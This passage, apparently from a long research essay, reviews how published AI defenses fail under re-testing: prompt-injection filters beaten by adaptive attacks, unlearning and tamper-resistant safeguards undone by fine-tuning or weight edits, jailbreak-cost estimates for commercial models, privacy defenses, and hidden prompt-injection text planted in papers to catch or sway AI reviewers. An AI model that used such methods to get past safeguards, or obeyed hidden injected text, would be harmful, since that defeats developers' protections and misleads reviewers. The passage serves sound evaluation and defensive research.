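The earlier figures for DataSentinel and Meta SecAlign come from their developers. Nasr and colleagues measured the other three on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a fixed attack from a public test set. They also reached attack success rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% against RPO.

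DataSentinel, like AI-Guardian, depends on a secret. It gives a second model a key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel assumes the text has hijacked it and rejects the text. But a text can pass this check and still change what the main model does. In the re-test, attackers got the main model to do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

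To detect instructions hidden in the text an assistant reads, MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time without the user's request. If the assistant takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, a hidden instruction probably caused it. The ICML paper's title calls MELON a "provable defense", but the method relies on a hidden instruction having the same effect in both runs. On one model, an attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when they knew how it worked.

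All four accepted defenses failed, but this is not a failure rate for accepted defenses in general, because Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve they tested to cover different techniques. They also left out defenses that fix a plan of action before the model reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them would have been certain to fail in most of the test scenarios. Those defenses suit fewer tasks, but they are an important exception to the twelve-out-of-twelve result.

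The results also depend on which model a defense protects. The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a useless defense would have received a perfect score in that test. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text with special symbols. Each test had about 80 scenarios, so these reductions are unlikely to be due to chance. Both defenses helped, but not nearly enough to rely on. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

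Six months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already tested eight defenses for assistants that use outside tools. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of them.

### Knowledge that unlearning left in place

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching the model to refuse. One of the best-known, RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals when a dangerous subject comes up. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), RMU lowered one model's accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9% on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Guessing would score 25%.

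That drop could mean that the knowledge was gone or only that the model could no longer express it. To find out, Łucki and colleagues tried to restore the answers without teaching the model anything new about the subject. If $a$ is the accuracy after an attack, the share of the lost accuracy that the attack recovers is

$$\frac{a-29.9}{64.4-29.9}$$

Retraining on ten examples from a collection that excluded the dangerous material raised accuracy to 61.6%, recovering 92% of the loss. Ten unrelated examples could hardly have taught the model hazardous biology, so it must have retained most of that knowledge. Cancelling the internal change that RMU makes raised accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original. Changing only the model's input text raised it to 53.9%, recovering 70% of the loss.

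Ordinary refusal training on the same subjects resisted attacks about as well. It lowered accuracy to 27.9%, and the most effective attack raised it back to 57.3%.

RMU's developers had reported that a standard automated attack did not work against it. The noise that RMU adds to the model also disrupts the attack's search, which resembles gradient masking in image classifiers. A version of the attack adapted to unlearning produced the 53.9% figure.

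RMU's developers had not promised that it would survive all of these attacks. They assumed that an attacker could only send the model questions, and they reported that retraining disables the protection. Łucki and colleagues had good reason to test stronger attacks, since anyone can modify a model released for download. But most of their results refute the broader belief that unlearning erases knowledge, not a claim that RMU's developers had made.

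### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) proposed a defense called TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that dangerous knowledge stays hard to recover. They tested it against 28 attacks, some lasting up to 5,000 training steps. In their conclusion, they called TAR the first method to prove robust under the testing they considered.

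ICLR 2025 accepted both the TAR paper and a critique of it. In the critique, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed used in training. In the original tests, the model did no better than guessing on hazardous biology questions after two of the attacks, and scored about 45% after the third. In the repeats, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

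The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the TAR paper had not misreported them. The trouble is that an attacker can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attack attempt had a hypothetical 30% chance of success, a paper that reports one attempt would probably report a failure, but an attacker who tries five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

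Qi and colleagues found the same problem in another defense, RepNoise. It was originally tested without random shuffling of the training examples, so every run gave the same result. With shuffling on, the most successful of five attack runs at two of the tested settings made the model about as harmful as one with no defense.

TAR's own paper had reported that a form of fine-tuning requiring less computation largely defeated the defense, but did not emphasize this in its claims. TAR also damaged the model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, partly because the model often produced nonsense, and it also gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions. On one test, the share of other harmful requests it answered rose from 22.2% to 32.2%.

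Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, showed that an attacker may not need to retrain the model. They trained their own versions of TAR and a similar defense, SEAM, and edited the weights directly to make the model less likely to refuse. On one set of requests, harmful answers rose from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

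Those figures favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. When they used separate requests to choose one version in advance, the success rates were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. SEAM clearly failed, but TAR's 26% depends on an attacker who can sort through 96 answers and recognize a useful one. The repeated runs by Qi and colleagues are less of a problem, because an attacker who finds one successful run can use that model for every request.

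### An award-winning privacy claim

A model can also reveal whether a particular record was in its training data. An attempt to find this out is called a membership inference attack. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals that the person has the disease.

Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued in *Privacy for Free* that dataset condensation protects privacy. This method replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one, mainly to make training faster. ICML gave the paper an Outstanding Paper Award.

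As part of its evidence, the paper compared condensation with a much simpler method, training on a small random sample of the data. It measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the success rate exceeds 50%, so random guessing scores zero. The reported advantage was 92.8% against random sampling and 1.06% against condensation. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, found that the correct figure for random sampling was 1.6%. The margin of error on the 1.06% was 1.20 points, so the paper had no good evidence that condensation protected privacy better than random sampling.

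The mistake came from giving the two methods different tests. Suppose there are 50,000 pictures, of which 25,000 count as members, and the random sample contains 500 of the members. A perfect attack can recognize the 500 pictures the model was trained on, but it cannot tell members from non-members among the other 49,500. Its best strategy is to call all of those non-members, which is correct for 25,000 of them. It therefore gets 25,500 of 50,000 right, or 51%, an advantage of only 2%.

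Now suppose the test includes only the 500 pictures in the sample and 500 others. A perfect attack gets all 1,000 right, an advantage of 100%. Dong and colleagues had used the first kind of test for condensation and this one for random sampling.

They disclosed the difference in their paper, writing "we vary a little bit the attack setting". They also reported that a version of condensation did about as badly as random sampling on the second test. A careful reader could therefore have found the problem without running any code.

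Training on condensed data also lowered accuracy. The resulting model was 59% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the best models trained on the full data exceeded 96%. Earlier work had reached 64% with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the result. Attackers had an advantage of less than 0.8% against that earlier method.

Carlini and colleagues also objected to the theory, because it assumed that the trained model was chosen by a method already known to guarantee privacy. Zheng and Li, in a later paper at the security conference NDSS, called the link between condensation and differential privacy "unfortunately problematic". They then designed two condensation methods that do provide differential privacy. Dong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to either critique.

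### Averages that hide the person most at risk

Privacy tests can mislead even when researchers apply them the same way to every method. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives the example of a system that reveals whether one person's record was in the training data and protects everyone else. With 50,000 people in the data, the system gets an almost perfect average privacy score even though it gives that one person no privacy.

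Ordinary models have a milder form of this problem. Aerni and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with no defense, using a threshold at which at most 0.1% of non-members were wrongly flagged as members. The attack identified about 4% of members across the whole dataset, but it detected the membership of the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures tend to be odd ones, such as a boat on land or people labeled "truck", because a model has to memorize them individually.

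The study re-tested five privacy defenses, four of which had passed peer review. It planted unusual records that a model would probably memorize, and adapted the attacks where a defense called for it. The attacks identified between two and more than fifty times as many training records among the planted records as in a random sample. One defense, which trained its final model only on synthetic images, had looked among the most private of the five, but the attack identified 72.2% of its planted records at a false positive rate of at most 0.1%.

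Another defense, SELENA, came with a proof that its underlying component reveals nothing about a record when an attacker queries only that record. The proof did not cover what the model learns from other records, so the model can leak information about a picture through a near-copy in the data. Using this leak, Aerni and colleagues identified 52.7% of the training-set members they had planted. SELENA's developers had thought such cases unlikely in practice, but CIFAR-10 contains some.

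The planted records are artificial, so these rates do not measure the risk to a typical person. The records are still a reasonable test, since someone who hands over a medical record wants it to stay private even if it is unusual. Aerni and colleagues also took a standard method that adds noise during training and tuned it for accuracy instead of a meaningful privacy guarantee. Defenses with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as this method.

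### Why these claims are harder to test

It is easy to check whether an attack on an image classifier worked, but harder to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that security problems in language models are less clearly defined than the older image problems, which makes progress harder to measure.

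Researchers often have another model judge the answers, because there are too many for people to read. Suppose a share $h$ of answers are really harmful. If the judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $q$ of the harmless ones, the reported attack success rate is

$$R=hs+(1-h)q$$

With invented values of 10% for $h$, 90% for $s$ and 20% for $q$, the reported rate is 27%, nearly three times the true rate. For image classifiers, a working attack sets a firm upper limit on robust accuracy. When a fallible judge decides whether an attack succeeded, some of the successes may not be real, so the limit is no longer firm.

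An automated attack searches for whatever scores well, so it can score well without defeating the defense. In a test of StruQ, the attack program got a high score by making the model repeat a meaningless string, which was not evidence for or against the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

The format of the questions can also affect a model's score. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on hazardous biology questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45%. TAR's developers had meanwhile found a problem in their training data and released a second version, which did not have this weakness.

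Strong attacks also take far more work than a reviewer can do in three hours. One standard automated method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to write a passage of 20 word fragments. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with their automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. Between them, the participants succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison somewhat favors the people, since many of them tried each combination and the search had only one run.

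### Attacks that do less than their authors report

Papers on attacks can also overstate their results. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translates forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic. The model stopped refusing, but its answers were too vague to be useful. A test that counts every non-refusal as a success will overstate what an attack can do.

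Łucki and colleagues found that some altered inputs got the RMU model to answer questions about dangerous subjects in conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The inputs that recovered the most accuracy on the multiple-choice test did not necessarily restore its ability to hold a conversation. The multiple-choice score is good evidence of whether the knowledge is still in the model, but weaker evidence of how much practical help an attacker would get.

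Overstating an attack's success can also mislead readers about defenses. If an attack produces only useless answers, blocking it prevents no harm, but a defense's developers can still report that they cut the attack's success rate from 43% to zero.

### Safeguards that are harder to break

Some commercial safeguards now hold up much better than others. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines this as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or hacking.

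| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested, $24 for hacking alone |

FAR.AI attributes the stronger results to more than a year of investment in layers of protection. A developer can combine refusal training with input and output filters and with monitors that scan the model's reasoning before it answers. Several layers do not guarantee safety, since Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters. But they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether a defense could be broken at all, while FAR.AI tested how few resources it would take. A safeguard that fails Nasr and colleagues' test can still stop most people who would misuse the model.

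The $14,000 figure is also specific to FAR.AI's toolkit. The toolkit recombines existing techniques, so it is closer to AutoAttack than to an attack designed for one company's safeguards. FAR.AI held some attacks back and says its headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

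## What the broken defenses reveal about reviewers

Committees have accepted dozens of defenses that researchers later broke. These cases alone don't show that reviewers can't tell a false robustness claim from a true one. The list of broken defenses would be the same if reviewers had rejected nine false claims for every one they accepted.

### The rejected papers

Call a defense sound if its robustness claim is roughly true and flawed if the claim is largely false. The committee can accept or reject either kind, but researchers have mostly studied one of the four combinations:

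| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Dozens of documented cases | Almost no data |
| Sound | A few that have survived re-testing | Almost no data |

Judging reviewers requires comparing how often they accept flawed defenses with how often they accept sound ones. Calculating either rate requires the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones.

In an invented example, three conferences each receive 36 papers on defenses and accept 12. Researchers later re-test every accepted defense and break nine of the 12 at each conference. The acceptance rate in this example is close to that of ICLR 2018, which accepted 337 of 1,013 submissions, or 33.3%, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 statistics*.

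| Conference | Flawed papers submitted | Flawed papers accepted | Sound papers submitted | Sound papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 9 (27%) | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| B | 27 | 9 (33%) | 9 | 3 (33%) |
| C | 20 | 9 (45%) | 16 | 3 (19%) |

Conference A accepted every sound defense and rejected most of the flawed ones. Conference B accepted sound and flawed defenses at about the same rate, and Conference C accepted flawed defenses at more than twice the rate of sound ones. The re-tests cannot distinguish these conferences because they cover only accepted papers.

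Someone deciding whether to rely on an accepted defense should trust all three conferences equally little. The odds that an accepted defense is sound are 3 to 9 at each of them, and they depend on two things:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})}\times\frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{flawed})}$$

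The first fraction on the right describes what authors submit, and the second measures how well reviewers choose. At Conference A the second fraction is 3.7, which is fairly good, but there were 11 flawed submissions for every sound one. Its reviewers could still have done better, because the conference did not have to accept 12 defenses.

The real mix of submissions may resemble Conference A's. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defenses "are quickly shown to be incorrect", though they presumably meant papers that had become public. The record of broken defenses is therefore good evidence that acceptance does not make a robustness claim reliable, but weak evidence about how much better than chance reviewers do.

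### How re-testers choose their targets

The re-tested papers are not a random sample of accepted defenses either. When Tramèr and colleagues expected two defenses to fail in the same situations, they re-tested only one, so their result is closer to a count of failed ideas than of failed papers.

Carlini says he has broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. He offers to buy dinner for anyone who breaks a new image defense from one of four leading security conferences before he does. He excludes machine learning conferences because there are too many of them. An attack on a prestigious paper earns more attention, and Carlini finds that defenses with serious flaws in their evaluation are usually easy to break. Researchers therefore tend to attack accepted papers that look weak, but the defenses they leave untested aren't necessarily sound.

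Athalye and colleagues largely avoided this problem by examining a whole conference, ICLR 2018, but they too looked only at accepted papers.

Researchers who re-test defenses can also make mistakes. In slides about the ICLR 2018 attacks, Carlini (2018) conceded that he and his colleagues might be wrong, even though they had reproduced the original results with the original weak attacks, shown their own results to the papers' authors and published their code. The first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" was faulty, although the corrected one still largely broke the defense.

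Reviewers do object to some defenses for weak testing. A collection of conference reviews hosted by Hugging Face, an AI company, includes a summary of the reviews of a paper that proposed combining several networks as a defense. According to the summary, the paper adds little to earlier work, tests only two sets of small images, and has several shortcomings in its experimental setup. The summary reads like a rejection, but it doesn't say that the robustness claim is false, and a sound defense with few experiments might get the same response.

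ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so someone could re-test every defense submitted in one year and compare the acceptance rates of those that hold up and those that break. They could also follow the rejected papers to later conferences. Nobody seems to have done either. Many rejected papers probably have no usable code, which would slow the re-testing.

### What reviewers wrote about defenses that later failed

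The reviews are more direct evidence of what reviewers noticed. In 2018 and 2019, NeurIPS published the text of its reviews of accepted papers, but not the scores. All four defenses discussed below later failed, so these cases cannot show how often reviewers notice or miss a problem.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) proposed a defense for face recognition. The defense identifies the parts of a network that respond to features such as eyes and noses, makes a copy of the network with those parts strengthened, and rejects a picture if the original and the copy disagree about it. NeurIPS made the paper a spotlight, which put it in the top 3% of submissions that year.

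None of the three NeurIPS reviewers of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) asked for an attack designed to beat the defense. One asked whether the method would work beyond faces, and another asked what would happen with overlapping features such as glasses and beards. The third objected to loose wording, including the terms "causality" and "gut feeling", and lowered their confidence score because they were not an expert on adversarial methods. This reviewer kept the same score after the authors agreed to change the wording. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) found the defense completely ineffective, even against attacks not designed to beat it.

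At the same conference, one reviewer of another defense did see the danger. Bafna and colleagues proposed to repair images in which an attacker had changed a limited number of pixels, using a mathematical technique that separates an image into simple wave patterns. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), this reviewer pointed out that the repair always gives the same output for the same input, and asked whether an attacker could design an image that gets past it. A second reviewer called the results compelling and mostly listed missing spaces and commas.

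The third reviewer noted that the paper's theorem guaranteed only an approximate repair, not a correct label, and that the repaired pictures contained visible artifacts an attacker might exploit. The reviewer wrote, "I would not be surprised if an attack is developed". After reading the rebuttal, the reviewer still expected an attacker who knew the defense to succeed, but still considered the paper a nice contribution. Tramèr and colleagues later broke the defense.

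The reviews of a detector accepted the next year were sharper still. The first NeurIPS reviewer of *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) noticed that the paper's evaluation used BPDA's substitute slope to attack the detector even where the real slope was available, as Sabre's evaluation would five years later. The reviewer asked for an attack using the real slopes and for other strong attacks aimed at the detector. A second reviewer asked what would stop an attacker from altering a picture repeatedly until it passed. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and Tramèr and colleagues published a successful attack two months after the conference.

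In the fourth case, the rebuttal seems to have made matters worse. The defense, based on error-correcting codes, had a reported robust accuracy of 57.8% on CIFAR-10. In their NeurIPS rebuttal, the authors added results for a stronger attack, presumably at a reviewer's request. They chose the top attack from a public leaderboard of attacks on a different model, which was trained with Madry and colleagues' method. The attack reduced their defense's accuracy only to 55.1% and the Madry model's from 47.0% to 44.7%, so the new defense still looked about ten points better.

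*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* appeared at NeurIPS in 2019, and the area chair's summary said it had "very promising results especially in the rebuttal". The rebuttal had answered a reasonable request for a stronger attack with another static attack, and the area chair took that attack's failure as evidence for the defense. Tramèr and colleagues later designed an attack specifically for this defense and reduced its accuracy to under 5%.

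So in at least two of the four cases, reviewers raised the right objection and the committee accepted the paper anyway. To catch more of these claims, a conference would need to act on such objections as well as find reviewers who raise them. However, NeurIPS published reviews only for papers it accepted. If this kind of objection usually leads to rejection, the published reviews contain only the exceptions. The four cases also include no defense known to have held up, so they don't show whether reviewers were more or less demanding with a method like Madry and colleagues'.

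### How much one could expect of reviewers

Some reviewers at NeurIPS in 2018 already applied the stricter standard, although the field was still working out how to test defenses, which might excuse those who did not. One reviewer of *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* checked that the authors had attacked their detector with full knowledge of how it worked. The same reviewer suggested cutting a section on attacks that made no attempt to evade the detector, calling that problem "uninteresting" and saying that others had solved it several times. The defense is not among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, so their results don't show whether this careful review led to a correct decision. But the review does show that whether a paper was held to the stricter standard in 2018 depended partly on who reviewed it.

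The excuse is weaker after February 2019, when Carlini and colleagues published their checklist for reviewers as well as authors. They call the section that tests a defense against attacks designed for it the most important in any defense paper, and they call an evaluation that does not attempt such a test "fundamentally flawed". The reviewers of the detector and the error-correcting codes wrote their reviews after the checklist appeared.

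In 2024, some researchers still did not share this understanding of the term. The Sabre paper said the defense was "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks". In a reply included in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, the Sabre researchers said they took "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and considered designing a new attack outside their paper's scope. A reviewer who checked only whether the paper mentioned adaptive attacks would have found that it did.

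A better argument for the reviewers is that acceptance means a paper is worth reading, not that its results are correct. The reviewer who expected someone to break Bafna and colleagues' defense seems to have taken this view. It is reasonable, since a paper that reports a wrong number can still contain a useful idea. Carlini accepts part of it. He writes that most defenses in security get broken, usually by an interesting new attack, and that he isn't asking reviewers for perfection. He wants them to reject papers whose claims are plainly impossible.

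But conferences also ask reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Even specialists such as Tramèr and colleagues read acceptance as a sign that a defense is sound. If a committee likes an idea but doubts the robustness figure, it could ask the authors to state that the figure applies only to particular attacks. Otherwise, people who read only the paper will not learn of the committee's doubts.

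Finding a successful attack can also be a research project, which nobody can expect from a volunteer with a stack of papers to review. That is a good reason not to blame the committee that accepted Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a defense that even Tramèr and colleagues at first expected to survive. It doesn't excuse the committee that accepted *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, because attacks that weren't designed for that defense were enough to defeat it.

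Reviewers also don't have to break a defense to question it. The reviewer who noticed the misuse of BPDA explained the problem in a few sentences. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject can ask for someone who does. Carlini says he knows nothing about complexity theory, but if a paper claimed to settle whether P equals NP, the field's most famous open problem, he would know enough to call it suspicious and ask for an expert. The reviewer of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* who lowered their confidence score had also recognized the limits of their expertise, but the published reviews contain no sign that the committee brought in anyone who had attacked such defenses.

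In 2024, Carlini estimated that hundreds of people, if not thousands, could break these defenses, so experts may not have been hard to find by then. He thought the reviewers of the flawed security papers were either unable to do the job correctly or too overworked to do it.

### Do bold claims attract reviewers?

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* suggests another reason committees accept false claims. It says reviewers are much more tempted to accept a paper that reports near-perfect robustness than one that reports a small improvement. Sabre claimed to cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%, which would have been a large advance.

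The NeurIPS reviews offer some support for this. The area chair for the error-correcting codes paper praised the results reported in the rebuttal, and the reviewer who asked for stronger attacks on the detector also complained that its results were below those of robust networks like Madry and colleagues'. Reviewers may therefore penalize a paper for honestly reporting a modest figure.

False claims could have an advantage even if reviewers treated every paper with the same care. Suppose that 20 groups submit defenses whose true robust accuracy is 45%. Nineteen measure it correctly, and one has a bug in its attack and reports 80%. If reviewers prefer higher figures and miss the bug, they will accept that paper first. The more weight a committee gives to reported accuracy, the more it favors papers that overestimate it.

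To test Carlini's suggestion, researchers would need both accepted and rejected defenses, re-tested with strong attacks. They could then estimate

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\beta_2 e$$

where $p$ is the probability of acceptance, $t$ is the robust accuracy found in the re-test, and $e$ is the number of points by which the paper overstated it. If reviewers see through exaggeration, $\beta_2$ should be zero or negative. If $\beta_2$ equals $\beta_1$, a point of exaggeration helps a paper as much as a point of real robustness.

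Even a large $\beta_2$ might reflect reviewers' preference for novel ideas rather than their response to the reported robustness, because new kinds of defense have tended to overstate their robustness more than variations on adversarial training have. To separate the two, a conference could give reviewers the same paper on the image classifier, with a robust accuracy of 54% in some copies and 80% in others, and compare how many in each group recommend acceptance and how many ask for an adaptive attack.

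## AI systems as reviewers and as testers of defenses

Few reviewers know how to attack a defense, and hardly any have time to run the code. A language model could help by reading the paper and writing a review, or by using the code to try to break the defense. Many reviewers already use models to write reviews.

### How much reviewing AI already does

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), an early large-scale study, estimated that language models had probably modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and other conferences after the release of ChatGPT. This counts only substantial changes, beyond spelling and grammar. The study found no such change in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

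The share had grown by autumn 2025, when reviewers were assessing ICLR 2026 submissions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis that classified 15,899 of the conference's 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as AI-generated. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), AI had edited or written parts of another 39%. A few months later, Dudík and colleagues ran a sample of ICML 2026 reviews through the same company's detector. It classified as human-written 52% of the reviews for which ICML had banned AI, and 37% of those for which it allowed limited use.

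Dudík and colleagues cite a test of five AI-text detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often labeled a review as AI-written when a person had written it and used AI only to polish the wording. But reviewers' own answers also suggest that AI use is widespread. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 91.5% of the reviewers who were allowed some AI use said they had used it.

### What the rules allow

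ICLR let its 2026 reviewers use language models but required them to disclose it, according to *Gen-Review* (2025). The paper was written by researchers who had received undisclosed AI-written reviews of their own work and thought poorly of them.

ICML banned AI from reviewing in 2025 and tried two policies in 2026, a conservative one that kept the ban and a permissive one that let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish text they had written themselves. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could not ask the model for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions to the authors, or an outline of the review. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of papers.

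In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. The true shares could be higher, because the survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught breaking the rules.

ICML hid text in the papers that made a language model leave a trace in its output, so that it could catch reviewers who used one despite a ban. It found that 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers had broken the ban, and it rejected 497 of their submissions. This method flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, so it missed most of the use that reviewers admitted to. It was designed to detect only reviewers who uploaded the paper to a model.

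The trap worked because language models can follow instructions that a human reader never sees. Authors can exploit the same weakness by hiding text that inflates the rating an AI reviewer gives. A conference that relies on AI ratings therefore has to assume that any submission may contain a prompt injection.

### Scores and decisions

*The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of ICLR 2024 papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one paper in each pair had received an AI-assisted review. ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often, and 4.9 points more often when their scores were borderline. But matching cannot remove every other difference between the papers. For example, a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with a paper might be more willing to let a model write the review.

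Dudík and colleagues used ICML's two policies to run a stronger test. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted the permissive policy and randomly reassigned a tenth of them to the ban.

| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
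| Reviews classified as human-written (sample) | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The policy changed how people wrote their reviews but had almost no effect on their verdicts. Many reviewers broke the rule, so the effect of AI itself could be larger. The share of reviews with some AI text was about 22 points higher under the permissive policy, and papers had an average of 3.8 reviews, so each paper received about 0.8 more AI-assisted reviews. If each of those raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, as in the 2024 result, the acceptance rate should have risen by about 2.6 points. It fell by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. On this rough calculation, an effect as large as the one from 2024 would probably have shown up, although the shares of AI text come from only a few hundred reviews and the models have changed since.

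Equal acceptance rates don't show that the committees chose equally well. The trial did not measure whether reviewers with AI found more errors. Area chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length removed half of that difference. A second comparison, between reviews of the same paper, showed no difference in quality. Longer reviews may simply look better, as they did when Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews at NeurIPS.

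### AI feedback and official AI reviews

AI can also comment on a review instead of writing it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this at ICLR 2025. The system read the paper and the review, then suggested improvements that only the reviewer and the program chairs could see. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

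The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews, and 18,946 of those received feedback. The system rated most of the rest good enough already. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The updated reviews grew by an average of 80 words, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them clearer and more informative than the originals.

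If a reviewer had written that the evaluation of the image classifier "could be more thorough", the system would probably have prompted them to say what was missing, and they might then have named an adaptive attack. But Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to add new ideas, so it would not have suggested such an attack to a reviewer who had never thought of one.

The AI conference AAAI produced complete AI reviews for papers at its 2026 meeting. In a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and committee members preferred these to human reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions. They also reported that the AI reviews misread some equations and tables, were too long, and had trouble distinguishing important problems from trivial ones. This last weakness matters for safety claims because an area chair can easily overlook a comment about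 a missing adaptive attack in a long list of minor complaints. The survey measured perceived accuracy, and respondents may not have checked whether the reviews were correct.

AI may be more useful for finding errors than for deciding what they mean for a paper. Dudík and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. In a later audit by Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-5 found thousands of mistakes in published papers, and most of the ones people checked were real.

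### Why a consistent reviewer can still be wrong

Reviewers have to reject some papers, but AI judges seem to rarely give low ratings. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers, then gave AI judges the same instructions. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely widened the spread. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35.

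The AI judges also favored AI-generated hypotheses over the scientists' own. They saw only the puzzle, its context and the hypotheses. One judge gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9, compared with 4.36 for the scientists' hypotheses.

Human reviewers don't set a high standard either. Using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues measured how often two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better. They agreed 61.0% of the time, and tossing a coin would give 50%. If scores follow a normal distribution and two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlate at $r$, the expected agreement is

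$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

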